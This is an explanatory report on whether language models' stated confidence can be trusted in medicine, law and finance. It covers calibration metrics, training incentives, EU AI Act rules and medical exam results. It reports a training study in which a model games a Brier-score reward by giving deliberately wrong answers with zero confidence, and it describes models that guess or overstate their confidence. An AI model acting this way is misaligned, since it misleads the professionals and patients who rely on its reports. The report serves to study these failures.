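# Trusting the stated confidence of language models in medicine, law and finance: what stands in the way of verifying it

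## What does it mean for a language model to express uncertainty?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and doctors, lawyers and financial analysts now ask them questions. Some of the answers are wrong, and these are often written as well as the correct ones.

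If a language model could reliably mark its own doubtful answers, a professional could check those and use the rest as they stand. Handing a case to a person because the model's confidence is too low is usually called deferral. The professional then cares about the accepted-answer error rate, which is the share of wrong answers among those not deferred.

Language models state their confidence when asked. For example, a model asked whether 9.8 or 9.10 is bigger, and how confident it is, might answer "9.8, 80%". Checking whether answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time requires comparing them with the correct answers.

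### Where the confidence comes from

Confidence reaches the user in five main forms, which differ a good deal in price and in the access they require.

| Form | Access needed | Cost per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, as a number | Text only | A few extra tokens |
| Hedging words | Text only | Nothing |
| Token probability | The model's internal probabilities | Almost nothing, since the model computes them anyway |
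| Agreement among repeated samples | Text only, in the simplest versions | Several full answers instead of one, sometimes plus a second model to compare them |
| Abstention | Text only | The question stays unanswered |

Stated confidence is the form of expressed uncertainty that anyone with a chat window can get. The model generates "90%" in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ties the number to the chance of being right. The number can also depend heavily on how the request is worded. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave object-counting questions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. With an ordinary prompt, the model attached 100% to answers that were right about half the time. When the prompt included one more sentence, telling it to be very cautious and assign low confidence to most answers, those it marked 100% were right about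 90% of the time, and those it marked 10% were right about 10% of the time. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but this result shows that a measurement of stated confidence describes a model together with a prompt.

Hedging words ("probably", "I'm not certain") are easy to produce but hard to score, because nobody has fixed what percentage "probably" stands for. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) dropped 54 cases in which a model answered with something like "maybe", because their plan had no rule for grading them. This was reasonable, but it means their results cover only confidence stated as a number and leave out hedging words, which are how people most naturally express doubt.

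Token probability is a more objective-looking measure of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard calculation, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. A fifty-token answer with 0.98 at every step gets only 0.36, so researchers often adjust for length. A deeper problem is that the calculation gives the probability of a particular wording, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability between them even though they are the same diagnosis.

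Access is also a problem, because many companies offer their models only through an interface that hides the internals (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*). Michael and colleagues could not get usable token probabilities for DeepSeek's models or for OpenAI's o3. They also noticed that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, it may write "therefore the answer should be: C", after which the token C is nearly certain to follow, however bad the reasoning was. For the three models where they could compare the two, token probabilities had about the same calibration error as stated confidence, or slightly more.

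Repeated sampling avoids the access problem. The user asks the same question ten times, and if eight answers agree, the confidence is 0.8. With free-form answers, the method must also determine whether differently worded replies mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a well-known method, uses a second model for this, and Liu and colleagues list it among the methods that need both a second model and several generations. Answers can also agree and still be wrong, since a model that has learned an outdated drug dose may repeat it all ten times. Abbasli and colleagues warn that sampling methods give overconfident estimates when the model's underlying predictions are poorly calibrated.

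The forms can be combined. Zhou and colleagues put each question to the model under five prompts, from very cautious to very confident. They then multiplied the average stated confidence by one factor for how well the answers agreed and another for how consistent the stated confidences were. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but the model has to answer each question five times.

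Abstention gives the user the least information. The model either answers or declines, and the user sees no confidence score and cannot tell how close the model was to making the other choice.

None of these forms reliably shows why confidence is low. "What is the capital of this country?" has no single answer until someone names the country, and a better model would not help. A question about an obscure statute has an answer, but the model may lack it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. A lawyer would handle the first by asking the client for more information and the second by researching the law. In tests by Abbasli and colleagues, existing methods only partly separated the two.

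### Four ways to grade it

A model has good calibration if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers it gives at 90%, about 90% are right. In symbols, for every confidence level $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. With $N$ answers in total and $n_m$ of them in group $m$,

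$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score is computed without grouping, as the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

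$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

An example shows how these come apart. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. Accuracy is 80% in the first group and 65% in the second, so

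$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.80 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.60| = 0.08$$

AUROC compares each of the 74 right answers with each of the 26 wrong ones, which makes 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs (48 × 14). Another 940 pairs are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (672 + 470) / 1,924, or about 0.59.

A second model gives the same answers but attaches 74% confidence to each. Its ECE is 0 because 74 of the 100 answers are right, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify errors because they are the same for every answer. The table also includes a third version, which corrects the first model's confidence labels from 90% to 80% and from 60% to 65%.

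| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 60%, as first reported | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.194 |
| 74% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.192 |
| Corrected to 80% and 65% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.187 |

The useless model scores better than the original on ECE and slightly better on the Brier score. Correcting the labels completely fixes calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged, because the same answers are still in the same two groups.

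An AUROC of 0.59 helps little in practice. A professional who checks only the 40 low-confidence answers finds 14 of the 26 errors, while checking 40 answers at random would find about 10. Of the 60 answers accepted without checking, 12 are wrong, an error rate of 20%, whereas the model's stated confidence implied 10%.

ECE also hides the direction of the error. In the example the model is too confident in one group and not confident enough in the other. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Here that is 78% minus 74%, or 4 points, because the two mistakes partly cancel. (With only 40 answers in a group, the gap between 60% and 65% could easily be luck.)

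### Why training can push confidence up

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models independently, argues that this grading rewards models for attempting every question and gives laboratories a reason to train them to do so.

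Reinforcement learning can introduce the same incentive into training itself. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reported confidence has no effect on the score, so training does not reward accurate confidence.

Companies also adjust their models to produce answers that people rate highly. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer an assured tone, this will train models to report more confidence than they should. They cite earlier work for this possibility but did not test it.

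One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a scheme from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. If $t$ is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

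Another remedy is to score the confidence directly, and here the Brier score has a useful property. Suppose an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, so the average penalty is smallest when $c = p$. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. Statisticians call a rule a proper scoring rule when honest reporting gives the lowest average penalty.

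But that last term, $p(1-p)$, is zero when $p$ is 0 as well as when $p$ is 1, so a model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence receives no penalty. Tan and colleagues found that this happens in practice when they trained Qwen 2.5, a small open model with three billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions about texts. With the Brier score as the only reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on every set, including easy mathematics problems where a reward for correctness alone gave 95%.

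The fix, which Damani and colleagues proposed earlier, is to add a point for a correct answer. The reward becomes $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. A model that reports its true chance $p$ of being right then earns $p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the reward also encourages correct answers. But if the Brier part counts double, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. On those harder questions, the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

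The experimental results closely matched what the algebra predicted. One text set was made harder by removing some of its source passages. On its hardest questions, training for correctness alone gave 21% accuracy, the balanced reward gave 20%, and the double-weighted reward gave under 10%. Training for correctness alone also produced the most overconfident models in most comparisons. On the larger mathematics set, the balanced reward left Qwen 2.5 well calibrated.

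So a model can learn to state honest confidence without losing much accuracy, at least in the case of small models. But the theory does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum. Another reward that met all the theoretical conditions still cut accuracy on the easier problems of the second mathematics set from 53% to 33%. All three models in the study were small, and every question had a clear right answer to grade against, so the result is encouraging for mathematics but less informative about legal opinions.

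### How things stand in 2026

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest recent check of stated confidence and set their analysis plan in advance. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The nine-point average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was made up. On science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all of them were underconfident. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

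The researchers built a test called LifeEval to isolate difficulty. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and reports the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American actuarial tables supply the real probability. For guesses within one year, the models reported 34% on average, but the real figure was under 10%. Within twenty years, they reported 81%, and the real figure was 92%. Stated confidence therefore rose by only 46 points while the real probability rose by 82.

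The simplest explanation is that stated confidence is noisy and follows difficulty too loosely, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If that is right, the nine-point average depends heavily on the mix of questions, and a tester could make the same model look overconfident, well calibrated or underconfident by changing the share of hard ones. Stated confidence is also less useful for deciding which questions to defer, since it is most inflated on those that most need a second look.

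Models that reason in writing before they answer did much better. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for those models and 0.48 for the others, and average ECE was 0.04 compared with 0.15. This is good evidence that the problem can be reduced, but LifeEval contains only one, repetitive kind of question, and the models may have seen the actuarial tables in training. All 11 models are also well behind current models.

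For the newest models there are figures on abstention. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in fields that include health, law and business, in which a model may answer or decline. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

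The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper Sol, both at maximum effort. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 4% each. Such large differences between leading models suggest that guessing depends on how a company trains its model and is not a fixed feature of the technology.

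The rate can also change quickly. It fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced a week-old model and lowered the rate from 60% to 54%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not comparable with these earlier figures and does not show that OpenAI's models got worse again.

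A low rate does not mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that mostly declines when it lacks the answer, ranks third on the leaderboard with a rate of 8%. A high rate also does not mean that most answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as its description implies, then the model answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 it failed to get right. Those 12 are a problem for someone deciding which answers to check, because the model gave an answer when it could have declined.

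## Why are medicine, law and finance called high-stakes?

Whether 12 wrong answers in 100 are too many depends on the consequences of each one. A wrong answer in a quiz loses a point, but researchers who study the confidence of language models usually point to fields where the consequences are much more serious. Liu and colleagues, for example, name healthcare diagnostics, legal analysis and transportation. Their list leaves out finance, which suggests that the label "high-stakes" is fairly loose.

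People usually call a field high-stakes for some mix of four reasons: errors do serious harm and are hard to reverse, the person affected often cannot check the answer, a professional owes that person a duty of care, and one error can repeat across many cases. These reasons apply to medicine, law and finance to different degrees.

### How well the label fits

Medicine is the clearest case of irreversible error, since nobody can undo a death or an amputation. In law, an appeal can correct some mistakes, but a missed filing deadline can end a claim for good, and no court can give back years spent in prison. Financial losses are easier to repair because money can be repaid, as when a bank refunds a wrong charge with interest. But a refused mortgage is harder to make up for after someone else has bought the house, and so are savings lost at 70.

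Patients usually can't check a diagnosis, and clients usually can't tell whether a court has overruled the case their lawyer relies on. In finance, a customer can recalculate a fee, but a rejected borrower rarely sees how the lender reached its decision.

The duty of care is strongest in medicine and law, where a doctor or lawyer must meet the standard of a competent member of the profession. In finance, the duty depends on the relationship. An adviser who manages a client's savings usually owes such a duty, while a lender generally owes an applicant much less.

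Finance is the clearest case of repetition, because a lender may run every application through the same model. Suppose a model has a 2% error rate and handles 1,000 applications. If its errors are unrelated, about 20 applicants get a wrong decision, and the number will rarely exceed 30. But if all 1,000 decisions depend on one point that the model has a 2% chance of getting wrong, there is a 2% chance that every decision is wrong, and otherwise all are right. The average number of wrong decisions is 20 in both cases, and a stated confidence of 98% is accurate in both, so stated confidence on single answers doesn't show the risk that all the decisions will be wrong together.

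| | Medicine | Law | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main harm | Injury, illness or death | Loss of a claim, a right or liberty | Loss of money or of access to credit |
| When an error shows | Hours for a lab test, years for a missed tumor | When an opponent or judge finds it, or never if the parties settle | A day for a price forecast, years for a loan |
| Who bears most of the loss | The patient | The client | The customer, the investor or the lender |

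The middle row matters for verification because nobody can score a model's confidence until the right answer is known, and sometimes it never is. A lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repay, but not whether the ones it refused would have.

### From stakes to a required confidence

The cost of an error determines how sure a model should be before anyone uses its answer unchecked. Let $W$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $D$ the cost of deferring the case to a person, and $p$ the probability that the model is right. Using the answer costs $(1-p)W$ on average, and deferring costs $D$. Using it is cheaper when $(1-p)W < D$, which rearranges to

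$$p > 1 - \frac{D}{W}$$

If a wrong answer costs \$10,000 and a check costs \$200, skipping the check saves money on average only when the model is more than 98% likely to be right. The threshold drops to 80% if a wrong answer costs \$1,000.

The threshold depends only on the ratio $D/W$, so a hospital doesn't need to put a price on an injury, but it does need to decide how many extra checks it would accept to prevent one. Accepting fifty checks per error gives the 98% threshold. The penalty scheme from Kalai and colleagues, which subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, follows the same rule. Compared with a right answer, declining loses $D = 1$ point and a wrong answer loses $W = 1/(1-t)$ points, so the threshold $1 - D/W$ equals $t$.

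The formula holds only if the person who takes over is always right. If that person is wrong with probability $e$, the expected loss from deferring is $D + eW$, and the threshold falls to $1 - e - D/W$. With a 3% human error rate, the 98% threshold becomes 95%. The relevant error rate is the one on deferred cases, which are probably harder than average.

The threshold can also depend on which answer the model gives. Suppose a false alarm about a heart attack costs \$1,000, a missed heart attack costs \$100,000, and a check still costs \$200. The model then needs 80% confidence to report a heart attack and 99.8% to rule one out, so a single threshold for all cardiology questions would not suit both answers.

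The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. A firm might pay the full \$200 for each check but only a tenth of the \$10,000 loss, with the client bearing the rest. The firm's own costs then imply a threshold of 80%, while the total cost implies 98%. For answers that fall between these thresholds, the firm saves money by skipping checks it should have made. A duty of care backed by liability is one way to close this gap.

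When stakes are high, confidence therefore needs to be accurate at the top of the scale, and an average such as ECE can easily miss miscalibration there. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, 100 of them with 99% confidence. If only 90 of those 100 are right and the other 900 answers are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is $0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.009$, which looks excellent. But at \$10,000 per error, using those 100 answers costs \$100,000, while deferring all of them would have cost \$20,000.

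The same nine-point error at lower confidence does no harm here. If answers marked 70% are right 61% of the time, they fall below the threshold either way and a person checks them. Underconfidence at the top of the scale is also fairly cheap, since an unnecessary check wastes at most \$200, while an undetected wrong answer costs \$10,000.

However, a calibrated model can still save no work. The earlier model that gave every answer 74% confidence would fall below both thresholds, so every case would go to a person. A useful model has to state at least 98% confidence on a fair share of its answers, and those answers have to be correct about that often. Confirming a rate that high takes many test cases.

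### Where EU law draws the line

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts uses into categories and sets no cost threshold. Under Article 6, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, AI can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if product safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

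Medical AI is mostly classed as high-risk through the product route. According to a table from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells, devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, but the simplest Class I devices are not. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, says diagnostic imaging and clinical decision-support software need outside assessment.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives the EU AI Act's full list of high-risk uses, which includes uses in credit, insurance and justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what falls inside and outside the list. The guidelines are not binding, and the compliance company Secure Privacy expects the final version by the end of 2026.

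| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Devices that need outside assessment, emergency triage, decisions on eligibility for public healthcare | The simplest Class I devices |
| Credit | Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Company credit, loans against securities, fraud detection |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies | Car and home insurance, handling of health insurance claims |
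| Justice | Drafting judgments, selecting precedents to fit the facts of a judge's case | Lawyers' own tools, keyword search of case law |

This line depends more on the power a decision has over an individual than on the size of the loss. The credit category includes a tool that scores applicants for small consumer loans but not one that helps someone buy shares, even if an error costs a million dollars. The Act's recital on credit and insurance, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives discrimination as one reason for including them. On the product route, the European Commission's draft does not count purely financial loss as endangering health and safety.

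A model that helps a judge interpret the law is classed as high-risk, but one that gives an attorney the same help is not, because the attorney does not act on behalf of the court. A client can still lose a case because of the attorney's mistake. Safeguards for attorneys' tools have to come from elsewhere, mainly the courts and the legal profession.

Under the European Commission's interpretation, human involvement does not affect whether a use belongs on the list of high-risk uses, so a lender can't escape the rules by sending doubtful applications to an employee. A provider can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished, but never if it profiles people.

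Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to include, where applicable, information that helps users interpret the output. This could include an explanation of a confidence score, but neither article mentions calibration or sets a test that such a score must pass. A provider could declare that its system is right 92% of the time without reporting how often it is right when it states 98% confidence, even though professionals are most likely to use those answers unchecked.

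Technical standards could fill this gap, but most of them don't exist yet. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

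Medical devices may never come under the full set of duties. A separate proposal to reform device law would keep them within the AI Act but lift its high-risk requirements (the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026)). The Commission could restore some of them later. The European Parliament scheduled a vote on the reform for December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)). If the reform becomes law in that form, medicine, which has the clearest case for the high-stakes label, would lose the AI Act's accuracy declaration for its devices, although device law would still apply.

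### Is the label just a habit?

A skeptic could object that researchers name these fields to make their work sound important and then test on trivia, and there is good evidence for this. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 methods for measuring the uncertainty of language models whose stated aim was to help people make decisions. Of the 22 sets of test questions that at least two of the papers on these methods used, 17 consisted of question answering or commonsense reasoning, two were medical, and none was dedicated to law or finance.

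They also graded each set on four criteria: whether it relates to a real task, whether its inputs look like real ones, whether people find it hard, and whether a bad decision could cause harm. Only two sets, both built from real Google searches, met the first three. None met the fourth, including the medical sets, presumably because a wrong answer to a test question hurts nobody. Fifteen of the 22 sets were multiple choice, but people hardly ever ask chatbots multiple-choice questions.

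The count misses newer work because Devic and colleagues drew their papers from two earlier surveys, and it would leave out a legal test that only one paper used. Some general test sets, such as MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, also include law and medicine. Still, the objection is basically right about the evidence, so a good calibration score in one of these papers is weak support for trusting a model in a clinic when it states 98% confidence. The objection does not show that the fields are low-stakes, since a wrong dose is dangerous whatever researchers test.

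Each of these fields also includes many low-risk tasks, and the AI Act allows for this by exempting some listed systems. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the example of a system that does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision. In the European Commission's draft, a court tool that sorts incoming claims by type can be exempt, but one that also recommends whether a claim is admissible cannot. The cost rule also gives the second tool a higher threshold. The threshold is 75% if a misfiled claim costs \$20 to correct and a check costs \$5, and 98% if a wrong recommendation on admissibility costs \$10,000 and a check costs \$200.

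So "high-stakes" describes tasks better than fields. But a task that looks clerical can have a high $W$. The draft leaves speech-to-text transcription of court hearings outside the high-risk category, though it states that inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights. If the software drops the word "not" from a witness's testimony, the error could do as much harm as a badly drafted judgment, and it would be harder to notice.

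## How accurate is stated confidence on medical questions?

Most of the evidence on stated confidence in medicine comes from exam questions, which have an answer key and are easy to reuse. Researchers have used them to measure calibration, discrimination and abstention, but seldom all three in one study, so a study that reports a good result on one measure often doesn't show how the model does on the others.

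### Older models on exam questions

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing-exam questions from five specialties, including surgery and psychiatry. Each question appeared in three wordings, for a total of 1,965, but three wordings of one question carry less information than three separate questions. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

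The gap between a model's average confidence when right and when wrong is a rough measure of discrimination, and it was small even for the better models. GPT-4o, one of the two most accurate, averaged 64.4% confidence when right and 59.0% when wrong. If its scores roughly follow a bell curve, the spread that Omar and colleagues report implies an AUROC of about 0.60, not much better than chance (0.50). Qwen2-7B, a small open model, was slightly more confident when wrong than when right.

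The averages also give some indication of calibration, though the study did not calculate ECE. GPT-3.5 was overconfident, with 82% average confidence and 49% accuracy, while GPT-4o was underconfident, with 63% confidence and 74% accuracy. Models of this generation therefore erred in both directions, and their confidence generally differed little between right and wrong answers.

Stated confidence might be inaccurate because the model has no usable signal about its own errors, or because it has one but states a number that doesn't reflect it. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found good evidence for the second explanation in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam, and recorded both stated confidence and token probability.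 Nearly all the stated scores were multiples of 5 above 80. For every model, token probability was clearly better than stated confidence at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine.

| GPT-4o on MedQA | Stated confidence | Token probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Share of answers above the best cutoff | About 62% | About 72% |
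| Errors among those answers | 5% | 2% |

The Brier scores are almost equal, so someone who looked only at them would see little reason to prefer either source. But a doctor who used token probability would check fewer answers and miss fewer errors. (The cutoffs are the ones that worked best on these same questions, so a fresh set would probably give slightly worse results.)

Token probability has practical limits. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not provide it at the time. They also required the models to answer immediately with a single letter, which avoids the problem that Michael and colleagues noticed in models that reason in writing first. Newer models have replaced all the models in both studies, so these figures are now mainly a baseline.

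### Do newer models do better?

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and five newer models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. The questions covered 20 specialties, with 100 from each. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. The study measured calibration but did not report discrimination.

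| Model | Accuracy | Average ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's calibration error is half of GPT-4o's. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration, since Gemini 2.5 ranked second on accuracy but fifth on expected calibration error.

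The best models may be even better calibrated than the table suggests. Each figure is an average of 20 separate ECEs, one per specialty, and each of those comes from only 100 answers. Luck alone keeps such an ECE above zero. If a perfectly calibrated model has accuracy $p$ and its $N$ answers fall evenly into $k$ confidence groups, its expected ECE is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{k\,p(1-p)}{N}}$$

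If a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 90% accuracy, chance alone gives it an average calibration error of about 0.02 when the answers are in one group and 0.05 when they are split into four. A score of 0.06 is therefore not far from what a perfectly calibrated model would get.

Averaged over the six models, ECE was lowest for skin diseases, at 0.041, and highest for social and preventive medicine, at 0.141. By the same calculation as above, chance alone would produce about the first figure, but the second is too high for that. Boie and colleagues suggest that training data may cover skin diseases better, or that preventive medicine has less clear-cut answers. A simpler explanation could be the hard-easy effect again, since accuracy was also highest for skin diseases and lowest for preventive medicine. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) also found that calibration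 and discrimination vary with specialty and type of question. A hospital should therefore not assume that an average over all of medicine applies to a particular department.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence of progress, from a test of five models on 500 MedMCQA questions. ECE was 0.119 for GPT-4o and 0.040 for GPT-5. Wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence made up 18% of all GPT-4o's answers and 3.4% of GPT-5's. They accounted for about five in six of GPT-4o's errors, compared with one in five of GPT-5's.

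This is probably the best evidence of improvement on medical exam questions, because it concerns the errors that a doctor is most likely to miss. But the study does not report how many right answers GPT-5 also marked below 80%. There were probably many, since GPT-5's average confidence was 81%, and a doctor would have to check those too.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of calibration, also found that newer models from other companies tend to be better calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Opus 4.5, released between the two other Opus models, scored 0.141, and the cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst ECE of all the models, at 0.344. A buyer therefore can't infer a particular model's calibration from its release date. None of these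 studies included models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### What can an exam show?

Medical exam questions are becoming too easy to be a good test of stated confidence. The testing firm Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because the best scores have reached about 96.5% (Vals AI's *MedQA*, updated April 2026). At that accuracy, a model gets about 35 of 1,000 questions wrong, which is a small sample for judging whether its stated confidence is lower on wrong answers.

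A bigger limitation is that the question writer has already done much of the doctor's work by selecting the relevant facts, listing the possible answers and making sure that one of them is right. The model's confidence only has to account for uncertainty among four or five options. In a clinic, it should also account for the chance that nobody has considered the right diagnosis or that a decisive test result is missing. The researcher Maximin Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same numeric confidence for patients unlike any in their training as for textbook cases. This evidence is anecdotal, but an ordinary exam score would not reveal the problem.

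Exam results are therefore most informative when a model fails to flag its errors. If it can't do so under these easy conditions, it is unlikely to do so with a messy patient record. Success shows only that the model has some usable signal about its own errors.

### Taking away the right answer

Researchers can make a multiple-choice exam less artificial by removing the correct option and letting the model decline to answer. Every remaining option is then wrong, so the test measures whether the model abstains.

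Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o, which is older and less well calibrated, chose it 38% of the time.

| With the right option removed | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 38% | 19% |
| Wrong answer with more than 80% confidence | 43% | 19% |
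| Wrong answer with lower confidence | 19% | 62% |

GPT-5 abstained less often than GPT-4o, but most of its wrong answers came with lower confidence, while most of GPT-4o's came with high confidence. A doctor who ignores every answer below 80% confidence would see a wrong answer in 19% of cases with GPT-5 and in 43% with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was therefore safer for users who read the confidence score, but more dangerous for those who do not.

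How often a model declines to pick a listed answer also depends a good deal on how that option is worded. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three question sets, one of them based on real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. On those cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time when it appeared alongside three wrong options. It chose "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time when those replaced "None of the above".

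Part of this drop may be reasonable. If a model has worked out the right diagnosis and it isn't on the list, the model can truthfully answer "None of the above" but not "I don't know". Either answer is still better than choosing a diagnosis the model could have ruled out. Guo and colleagues also found that the gap between accuracy and abstention generally widened as models within a family got larger.

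In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) showed models the answer options but hid the question. The models rarely abstained, even though they had an explicit option to do so and the prompt presented abstaining as a matter of patient safety. This result is hard to dismiss as a dispute over wording, because no one could justify a medical answer without seeing the question.

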